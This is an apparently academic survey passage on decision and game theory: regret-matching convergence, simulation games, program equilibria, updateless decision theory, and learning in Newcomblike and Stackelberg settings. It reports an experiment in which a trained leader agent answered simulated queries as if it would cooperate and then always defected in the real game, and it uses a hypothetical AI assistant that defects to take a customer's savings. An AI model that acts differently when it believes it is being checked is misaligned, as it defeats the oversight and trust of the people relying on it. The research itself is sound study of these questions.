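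The remaining four are forms of *regret matching*, a method that had already had great success in computer poker. For each action, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that action would have been than the current policy, measured by causal expected utility without dividing by N. The next policy gives each action a probability proportional to its total, ignoring negative totals. In the variant called RM+, a total that falls below zero goes back to zero. For the original driver, starting at p = 0.5, RM+ works as follows:

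| Round | p | Added to the total for continuing | Added to the total for exiting | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.24 | −0.56 | 2.74 and 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 2.76 and 1.40 |

In the fifth round, p is 0.664, already close to 2/3. The steps start very large and shrink without tuning.

In the experiments, the researchers counted an algorithm as converged when no deviation would gain more than one millionth. Most runs had a limit of four hours. The researchers ran each of the seven local methods from 12 random starting policies and report the median. They tried several settings for each gradient method and kept the one that worked best.

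| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it reached the best value of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad (adaptive gradient descent) | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

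AMSGrad converged most often, helped by having its settings chosen from 27 combinations. RM+ had the best average rank for speed. Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 34,000 nodes, Gurobi took 1 hour and 42 minutes to reach a value that RM+ reached in under three seconds.

The local methods did best on the simulation problems. All seven reached the same value on each one, and that value matched the proven optimum wherever Gurobi finished. This is encouraging for recast problems, but agreement among local methods does not prove that a larger problem has no better policy. On one random problem with about 12,200 nodes, for instance, no local method had a median above 0.97, although Gurobi proved that the optimum was 1.00.

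The 2026 paper also gives cases where the local methods do very badly. For example, if expected utility is 16p²(1 − p)², the best policy is p = 1/2, with a value of 1. Regret matching's first move is so large that it lands on p = 0 or p = 1, where the value is 0, and it stays there because both policies are ratifiable. Gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough. In another case, gradient descent gets stuck and regret matching does not. In a third, all the methods are likely to end at a policy far from the best.

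In separate work published in 2026, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a version of RM+ always converges to an approximately ratifiable policy, but that plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

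## When the other agents also simulate or reason strategically

The recasting with copies takes the dependence function F as given. Newcomb's predictor fills the box by a fixed rule, and Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, point out that the literature generally does not treat the predictor as strategic. Suppose instead that the predictor wants to give the million only to one-boxers and has to pay for each forecast. If it were sure that the agent would one-box, it would save the fee and fill the box without making a forecast, and the agent could then take both boxes and still get the million. F is therefore no longer given and has to be worked out as part of the problem. A solution is usually required to be a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This requirement is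 like ratifiability, with other players in place of the agent's other decision points.

### Paying to simulate the other player

In the *simulation games* that Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study, one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from the company Bobble. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI, and then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The AI cannot tell whether it is being simulated. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

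| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium and nobody earns anything. With it, she can't simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and Alice would then do better to skip the simulation and keep the $7,000, which would tempt Bobble to defect. In the new equilibrium, both players randomise:

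- Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, and 150 times the probability of blind trust by defecting. These are equal if Alice trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time.
- If Bobble defects with probability d, trusting blindly is worth 25 − 125d to Alice and simulating is worth 18 − 25d. These are equal at d = 0.07.

Alice then expects $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. The old outcome is also still an equilibrium. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, even simulating is not worth the fee, so Alice walks out.

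To Bobble, Alice looks like an unreliable predictor. If Bobble cooperates with probability x, she trusts it with probability 1/6 + (5/6)x. But the 1/6, the probability that she trusts blindly, depends on Bobble's payoffs. If Bobble could steal only $100,000, Alice would have to trust blindly 1/4 of the time to keep it indifferent. Lowering the simulation fee makes Bobble defect less but does not make Alice simulate more often, since Bobble's payoffs stay the same. At a fee of $1,000, Bobble defects 1% of the time, and above $20,000 the equilibrium with simulation disappears.

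Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. More exactly, suppose both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could credibly commit to an action. Then, subject to a condition on ties, allowing simulation with any small enough reduction in payoff creates an equilibrium that is better for both than all the old ones.

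In other games simulation does harm. In a zero-sum game it can only benefit the simulator. In the following game, it can hurt the simulator, who chooses the row and whose payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player always does better with Left, so the only equilibrium is Down and Left, and the row player gets 2. Free simulation gives the column player the advantage of a leader who commits first. This adds an equilibrium in which the column player chooses Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player then gets only 1.

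Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a joint project, after which one of them locks the money behind a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money, so the partner who would set the password expects this and refuses the project. Kovařík and colleagues show that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation helps, in the sense of adding an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium without it, so a fast method for all games is unlikely.

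### When the simulator learns only the probabilities

Alice's programmer finds out exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI randomises. In the tree of copies, by contrast, a copy and the original draw their actions independently. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the other player's probabilities. This is closer to the tree, though the simulator sees the whole policy instead of a few samples from it.

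In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice and her partner, Bob, each gain 20 if he cooperates. If he defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. Bob sends a robot to act for him, and Alice can simulate it at a cost of 2. If the robot always cooperated, Bob could replace it with one that defects 1% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He could keep raising the defection rate until the robot cooperates with probability 100/120, or 83.3%, where Alice's expected gain from trusting it is zero. She then cannot recover the simulation fee, so she has no reason to simulate, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. They prove that this kind of simulation never helps in games where the simulated player can see the simulator's move before acting.

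A safer way to trust the robot can help Alice. Suppose that under partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, while Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 if it defects. The robot cannot tell partial trust from full trust. Alice now switches from full to partial trust once the robot's probability of cooperating falls below 75/85, or 88.2%. Bob prefers full trust, so he doesn't lower the probability past that point. Trusting the robot is then still worth 5.9 to Alice, which is more than the fee.

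In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 9/29 and trusts partially the rest of the time. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17.2, whereas both would otherwise get nothing.

Learning only the probabilities can also be an advantage. In the password example, the simulator would learn only that the password is random, which wouldn't help it guess the password, so the project could go ahead.

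### Simulations inside simulations

If two players each decide to do whatever a simulation of the other does, every simulation must run another simulation, and neither player ever acts. The tree construction avoids this because its copies choose without simulating anyone.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies players who share a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation is not enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have just watched one know that they are real and that their actions will not affect the other player's choice, so they defect.

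Now suppose the simulated players have the device too. Each time the device would run a simulation, it does so only with probability δ, say 0.99; otherwise the players must act immediately. The chain of simulations is then certain to end. The players at the bottom act first, having seen nothing. Players at each higher level see what happened at every level below them, so the real players see every simulation before they act. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs, and all players, real or simulated, care only about those payoffs.

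This is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over:

1. The device runs exactly k simulations with probability δᵏ(1 − δ).
2. Treat the deepest simulation as round 0, the one above it as round 1, and reality as round k. Players in each round have seen all the earlier rounds but do not know whether there will be another. This is a repeated game that continues after each round with probability δ and pays only for the last round.
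3. Round t is the last with probability δᵗ(1 − δ), so its payoffs have that weight in expected utility.
4. In an infinitely repeated game where every round pays and each is worth δ times as much as the one before, round t has the same weight, δᵗ(1 − δ), once the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

Every combination of strategies therefore has the same expected utilities in the device game as in the infinitely repeated game. The chance of a further simulation, δ, corresponds to the players' patience, and the chance of stopping, 1 − δ, corresponds to the chance that a repeated game ends after any given round.

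A familiar way to sustain cooperation in repeated games is to cooperate until someone defects, and then to defect forever. If both players follow this strategy with Dorothea's payoffs, cooperating is worth 3. Defecting brings 5 if the player is real, and 2 if she is simulated, because both players will then defect at every level above. Its value is

5(1 − δ) + 2δ = 5 − 3δ

which is at most 3 when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.99, defecting is worth only 2.03.

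This calculation gives the player a probability of 1 − δ of being real, and the dispute between thirders and double halfers does not affect that number. Unlike the copies in Theodora's tree, who could not see the record, a player here knows how many simulations she has watched. Any given number occurs at most once in a history, so she never faces a decision point that she might pass twice. GT and double halfing both give probability δⁿ(1 − δ) to being n levels below reality, however many simulations she has seen. (Other halfers get a different answer, as they do in ordinary repeated games.) The argument also does not depend on one's view of Newcomb's problem, because the possibility that someone is watching gives the player an ordinary causal reason to cooperate.

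Because the games are equivalent, the *folk theorem* for repeated games also applies here. A player's *minimax* value is the lowest payoff the others can force on her when she responds as well as possible. Any combination of payoffs that the players could jointly produce, and that gives each player more than her minimax value, is achieved by some equilibrium if δ is high enough.

The equilibria include unfair outcomes. One player could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. If δ is close to 1, the defector gets roughly 3.2 and the partner 2.7, which the partner accepts because the alternative is 2. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. In other games, the device can support outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues expect few such cases in practice, because each player has to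 agree to use the device and would probably do so only if they expected to gain.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma breaks down if players know the maximum number of simulations. If the device never runs more than three, players who have seen three simulations know that they are real and defect. Players who have seen two can then expect those who have seen three to defect regardless of their own choice, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to players who have seen one simulation and then to those who have seen none, so everyone defects.

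The players must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. This is easy if, say, two donors each give a trusted third party a short program that reads a list of past results and returns an amount to donate. It is much harder if the programs have to log in to the donors' bank accounts, since the simulation would then need a convincing replica of the bank.

### Programs that run each other

Without a shared device, players can submit programs that act for them and read each other's source code. In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player could do better by submitting a different program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players might submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz showed that comparing code can support any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least their minimax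 value. But two versions of the program that differ by one irrelevant line would defect against each other. Programs that cooperate if they can prove the opponent will are more robust, but such a proof may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

Oesterheld (2018) proposes a simpler program in *Robust program equilibrium*. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another. Each program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate. At ε = 0.05, this takes 20 program runs on average, counting the first.

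Anyone who faces this program and cooperates with probability p faces a dependant with

F(p) = ε + (1 − ε)p

which is the response of a dependant who sometimes runs a single copy. In this case, the copy actually exists. With Dorothea's payoffs, the opponent's expected utility is

2(1 − p) + 3F(p) = 2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)p

so the opponent does best to cooperate as long as ε is below 1/3. The joint device had the same limit on its stopping chance.

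The player who submits F must also have no better option. Against an opponent who always cooperates, Oesterheld's program earns 3, but a program that always defects would earn 5. Oesterheld's program and unconditional cooperation are therefore not an equilibrium, although two copies of Oesterheld's program are.

The number of simulations a program runs can determine which outcomes are stable. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a game in which the first player has $3 and can either keep it or send it to a second player, who then receives $6. The second player can return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose the second player's program keeps all $6 with probability q.

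| The first player sends the money if | Second player's expected payoff | Best q |
|---|---|---|
| one simulation is fair | (1 − q)(2 + 4q) | 0.25, worth 2.25 |
| two independent simulations are both fair | (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) | 0, worth 2 |

The second player gains by being greedy occasionally when there is one simulation, but does best by always being fair when there are two. The first player then gets $4 instead of $3.

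### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program does not extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they stop. The probability h that the process ends satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², and for small ε the relevant solution is ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, the programs finish about 5% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program work out its depth before simulating the others. It reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs at every smaller count by giving them the same sequence with the beginning cut off. No chain of simulations can then be longer than the original count. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with that count, but most are duplicates,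 and storing the results keeps the average running time finite.

What the players can achieve depends on whether they share the random sequence.

| Type of program | Payoffs reachable in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Depth-counting programs, shared sequence | All that the players could produce together, even by coordinating their randomisation, if each gets more than their minimax value |
| Depth-counting programs, private sequences | All that they could produce by acting independently, with the same condition, if each player's utility is a sum of separate effects of each player's action; in other games, sometimes fewer |
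| Any programs that use others only by running them, private sequences | Some that the depth-counting programs miss, but not everything; the exact set is an open question |

Cooper and colleagues use a story about three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show what private sequences rule out. If all cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can run off with 14, but if both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. So the other two can punish him effectively only if they act together.

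Suppose he submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout all the simulations that another pirate runs. Each of the others then sees him defect with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what he really does. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. His expected payoff is

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10) = 10.75

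which is better than 10. If the others punish him by defecting instead, he still gets about 10.66. With a shared sequence, they would see the same simulated history and could hire lawyers at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that without one, no programs that only run each other can keep all three pirates cooperating for certain.

Later work relaxes the assumption that programs can read each other completely. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives each program a probability distribution over what the opponent's program might be. This is the usual program game if the distribution always singles out the true program, and the original game if the distribution never depends on the true program, in which case mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's experiments on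 intermediate cases, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain, and also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model where more successful programs become more common.

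## Making the whole policy the thing that is chosen

A tree of copies makes the dependence on a policy causal by splitting that dependence among many decisions. Adding a single move at the start, in which the agent picks its policy, can also make the dependence causal, because everything that responds to the policy does so afterwards.

### Adding a first move

For Newcomb's problem the method gives the tree below, where p is again the probability of one-boxing and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box.

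```
Agent picks p
 └─> Predictor responds
      ├─ full box, with probability F(p)
      │    ├─ one-box, with probability p:       $1,000,000
      │    └─ two-box, with probability 1 − p:   $1,001,000
      └─ empty box, with probability 1 − F(p)
           ├─ one-box, with probability p:       $0
           └─ two-box, with probability 1 − p:   $1,000
```

The agent makes only one decision, when it chooses its policy p. By the time it stands in front of the boxes, its act is a chance event. The choice of p causes both that act and the predictor's response, so a causal reasoner chooses the p that maximises ex ante expected utility.

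Making the whole policy the thing that is chosen works for every dependence function, including those that no number of copies can reproduce, such as 4p(1 − p). The agent needs no self-locating beliefs, because there is only one decision point. It also can't get stuck on a bad but ratifiable policy, because at the first move it compares each policy with all the others.

The agent now has infinitely many options, though, and sometimes none of them is best. Suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when p is greater than 1/2. The agent then does better the closer p is to 1/2, as long as p stays above 1/2. The value of its policy can be arbitrarily close to $1,000,500 but can't reach it.

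On the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, used a related tree to model updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. The tree is a one-player game with information sets, and its solution is whichever set of action probabilities has the highest expected utility at the root. One of the test cases is Counterfactual Mugging. In a common version, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Someone who has just seen heads gains nothing by paying, but a policy of paying is worth

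0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

cousin_it's tree needs a decision node for the simulated agent to get this answer, much like the copies in Theodora's tree. If the agent picks its policy first, the predictor can respond to the policy directly. Neither tree covers Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. That problem depends on what the agent can prove, and a game tree cannot represent uncertainty about mathematical facts.

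One also has to say what kind of policy the first move fixes. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant pointed out that an agent might either fix a probability for each decision point, with fresh randomness every time, or randomly select one complete deterministic plan. In his example, two copies in identical rooms win if one chooses A and the other B. They win half the time with fresh randomness but never with a single plan. The absent-minded driver also needs fresh randomness for his best policy.

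### The policy as a node in a causal graph

A causal graph can also represent the first move. It has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it and leaves those leading out. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is the agent's *decision rule*, which is the same as its policy in a problem with one decision.

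```
decision rule ──> prediction mechanism ──> prediction ──> payoff
      │                                                     ▲
      └────────────────────> act ───────────────────────────┘
```

An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act. The prediction stays as it was, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more. An intervention on the decision rule changes the payoff along both paths, so one-boxing is better. The two calculations are

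- choosing the act: E(U | do(act), observations)
- choosing the rule: E(U | do(rule))

The second formula also does not condition on the agent's observations. In the version with two transparent boxes, the agent sees the million before it chooses. If it conditions on seeing the full box, it will prefer two-boxing even when it compares whole rules. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it selects the rule without conditioning on what the agent has seen. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that always takes both transparent boxes expects $11,000. An agent that takes only the million when it is there, and the $1,000 otherwise, expects $990,010.

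Their classification combines this distinction with three ways of computing expected utility.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Functional, with updating | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
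| Functional decision theory | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but still defects in a prisoner's dilemma between twin programs with identical source code. If intervening on one twin's policy means changing what the code does on that twin's machine, the other twin's policy stays the same, and defecting is better. If it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, both policies change. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality *physical* and the second *logical*, and functional decision theory uses the second. A successful recasting therefore needs both a policy node and arrows from it to everything that depends on the policy. In the twins' case, physical causation does not provide the arrow to the other twin.

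Without such arrows, choosing a policy can be equivalent to choosing each act separately. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied agents that act repeatedly in a world whose hidden state influences both their acts and what they observe. They found two natural versions of EDT, depending on whether the agent updates on its next act or on its whole policy, but only one of CDT. Their graph has nodes for acts but none for the policy, so intervening on a policy means intervening on each act in turn, and none of these interventions changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

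Treating the policy as the thing chosen also removes a contradiction from problems in which the agent can see what was predicted. Suppose an accurate predictor shows the agent a full box if and only if it predicts one-boxing, and the agent's rule is to one-box only when the box is empty. The predictor is then wrong whatever it predicts. Meacham avoids this by forbidding such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead make predictions depend on the rule and never on the act, so the predictor forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*, which every rule specifies.

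### Whether the agent ever has this move

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that makes the main objection easy to see. On Friday, a psychologist predicts whether someone will turn down an offer of $1,000, and pays $1,000,000 into their bank account if he expects them to refuse. On Monday he makes the offer. A first move that causes the deposit has to come before Friday, so a person who hears the offer on Monday can no longer make it, even if they agree it would have been a good one.

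One reply appeals to commitment, since before Friday a causal reasoner would pay to be bound to refuse. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent who acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to act gets the same results, even if it never had the chance to commit. They are right about the results, which explains why a designer might build such an agent. But the person on Monday still has no causal reason to refuse, because accepting adds $1,000 to whatever is in the account. Barnett nevertheless defends a policy-based form of CDT, and argues that ignoring some of one's observations is a virtue when one has to give others reliable assurances.

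Under functional decision theory (FDT), by contrast, the agent still has something to choose on Monday that bears on Friday's deposit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In their account, a CDT agent intervenes on a physical fact about what its body does, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a logical fact about what its decision function returns. If the psychologist's forecast depends on the same function, the function's output determines both the forecast and the answer on Monday, so choosing that output takes the place of the first move.

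It is hard to say what would have been true if the function had returned something else, because a deterministic function has only one output for a given input, and any other output is mathematically impossible. MacDermott and colleagues say that this gives FDT an *epistemic problem*. One could estimate the effects of acts by assigning them at random to similar agents, provided that the predictor didn't foresee the assignment, and one could estimate the effects of decision rules by assigning rules. Nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. A further problem is that *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea that exact copies are fully under an agent's "logical control", but Newcomblike problems also include reasoners who are only approximately like the agent.

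MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It conditions on the decision rule, so it needs no account of logical causation, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. It is also very close to the ex ante standard that Cooper and colleagues use, and causal theorists have the same doubts about it. The first move is a convenient way to calculate what a policy is worth, but it provides a weaker reason for acting on Monday than the argument from copies, in which the agent has at least some probability of being able to cause the deposit.

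The objection does not apply when someone chooses a policy before others respond to it, as a company does when it releases software that acts on its behalf. But software often learns its policy by trial and error, and this process may produce a policy that the company would not have chosen.

### What trial and error converges to

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. A company could compare careful and aggressive driving by having a car pick a style at random each day. Other drivers would not know which style it had picked, and careful days would probably look better. Once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they are careful, some drivers cut them off, and careful driving loses part of its advantage. The experiment measures the effect of driving carefully for a day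 under the random policy, but not the effect of changing the policy to always driving carefully.

*Newcomblike decision processes* model cases in which others respond to one's policy by letting transitions and rewards depend directly on that policy. The environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas the other players in a standard game respond rationally. Its response may even depend on what the policy would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an environment that runs the agent on a copy of its actual history in which every reward is zero. The agent receives 1 if it would have acted the same way and −1 if not, which rewards it for choosing actions that don't depend on its past rewards.

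Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average future reward from each action and, over time, more often choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10, the small one is 5, and the predictor fills the box with probability p.

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| One-boxing, while following policy p | 10p |
| Two-boxing, while following policy p | 5 + 10p |
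| The policy as a whole | 5 + 5p |

Two-boxing looks better by 5 whatever the learner's current policy is, so the learner two-boxes more often. As p falls from 1 to 0, the learner's average reward falls from 10 to 5.

Their main theorem covers any learner that satisfies two conditions. Its probability of taking an action with the highest estimate must approach 1, up to any small margin, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy of such a learner does converge, the limit is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise some other action would be better under the limiting policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning satisfy the accuracy condition if they keep exploring, they use suitable learning rates, and the environment responds continuously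 to the policy.

Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, whereas one-boxing was the only one when the predictor used a copy of the learner in Newcomb's problem. The test is the same, but the predictor's response is now part of the environment, so the learner counts only what its real act adds and gets no credit for a copy's decision.

A learner that stops exploring has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good under its policy. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner may stay with one-boxing if it tries two-boxing too rarely to discover the extra 5. Some optimal policies don't meet even this condition. Suppose action 1 pays 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and action 2 pays 1 less, where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy is p = 0.505, but action 1 always looks better to the learner.

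Every Newcomblike decision process that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that almost always takes its highest-valued action and explores less and less often cannot converge to this policy. A *softmax* learner, which gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, can do so in principle. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never converges, because its updates near the only ratifiable policy push it away on average.

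Their experiments support this. They simulated a softmax learner in a version of Death in Damascus where the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 runs per setting, the learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10 and the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities, the learners kept cycling between the three moves. The researchers suspect that the learners never converge in this game but have not proved it.

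Even when a learner's policy does not converge, the share of time it spends on each action may converge. For problems with one state and learners whose policies become nearly deterministic, Bell and colleagues show that if these shares converge, all actions with a positive long-run share must be equally good when always played. In their Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so such a learner's shares cannot converge to a mixture of the two.

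A learner can avoid these failures by assigning values to whole policies, which applies the first move to learning. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners reach the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In 2021, Bell and colleagues were still unsure whether this is practical with a large space of policies.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

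Juan Perdomo and colleagues drew a parallel distinction in 2020 for *performative prediction*, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. A forecasting rule is *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data that arise when people respond to it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would have a lower error when each rule is judged on the data that would arise in response to it. Stability corresponds to ratifiability, and optimality to the ex ante standard.

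For example, suppose a bank predicts that borrowers will default with probability θ and charges more interest when θ is higher, so they actually default with probability 0.1 + 0.5θ. The bank wants to minimise its squared error, which averages 0.1 + 0.3θ.

| | Forecast θ | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the bank starts with a forecast of zero and keeps refitting it to the latest data, the forecast rises to 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches 0.2. The optimal forecast is wrong about the default rate, but it leads to cheap loans, fewer defaults and more predictable borrowers.

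Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated refitting converges to a stable rule if the measure of error is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the forecast. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal rules are close together. In Newcomb's problem, however, the ratifiable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of the range.

### Letting the others query the policy during training

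A trained system can still reach the best policy if its training includes the process by which others respond to it. The standard model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and one or more followers then respond. In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) build on work by Gianluca Brero and colleagues and divide each training episode into two parts.

1. The followers work out their response by asking the leader what it would do in various situations. The leader answers with actions and receives no reward.
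2. The leader and the followers play the actual game, with the followers' policies now fixed, and the leader receives its reward.

The followers may use any method that learns about the leader only through such queries, including trial and error. The leader then faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which its answers cause the followers' behaviour. This problem has the same structure as the tree of copies, with queries in place of the copies' decisions. It also has the same limits, so a bounded number of queries, each answered with a fresh random draw, cannot exactly reproduce a response that changes discontinuously with the leader's policy.

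Suppose Newcomb's predictor asks the learner once which boxes it would take, and fills the opaque box accordingly. As in the version with a copy, answering "one box" gains the learner $1,000,000, while taking one box in the real choice costs it $1,000. A learner that gives credit to both decisions moves towards one-boxing, but one that updates only on the real choice moves towards two-boxing at every value of p. The October 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) proves that an update based on gameplay alone can lower the leader's expected payoff in this way, even on average.

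The leader must also be unable to treat queries differently from real play. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by adding one bit to the leader's observations that told it which part of the episode it was in. During the queries, the leader learned to answer as if it would cooperate first and then copy the follower's last move, so the follower cooperated. In the actual game, the leader always defected. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also require that the leader earn nothing while the followers are still learning. Otherwise, it may favour a worse policy because the followers adapt to it faster.

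Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that, under these conditions, every leader policy has the same expected return in the training problem as in the original game. The proof follows the one for trees, with queries in place of copies.

The leader must also see the queries. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard kinds of reinforcement learning can fail when followers respond perfectly but out of the leader's sight. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader does well by threatening to punish defection. A follower who knows about the threat never defects, so the leader never has to punish and doesn't learn from experience to keep the threat. When they hid the queries in experiments, the leader failed at every learning rate they tried. An evolutionary method still succeeded because it scores each policy as a whole.

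To make training faster, they first trained a follower against many random leader policies, so that it could respond well after a handful of questions. On twelve repeated games with two actions, the leader reached or came very near the best possible score within about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier evolutionary method had similar reported scores at 1.28 billion steps, but no learning curves were published, so it may have reached those scores much sooner. With followers who learned from scratch each time, as in Brero and colleagues' method, training took at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games the leader was still far from the best score after two million.

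### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly relaxed assumptions about what the leader knows and how followers behave. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Maddux and colleagues (2025) let a leader learn from its own costs without seeing what the followers want, and Frankel and colleagues (2025) gave guarantees for followers who keep learning as the leader changes. Both results need strong conditions on the followers' game. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) returns to Newcomb's problem and holds that CDT and EDT both misdescribe the environment's causal structure.

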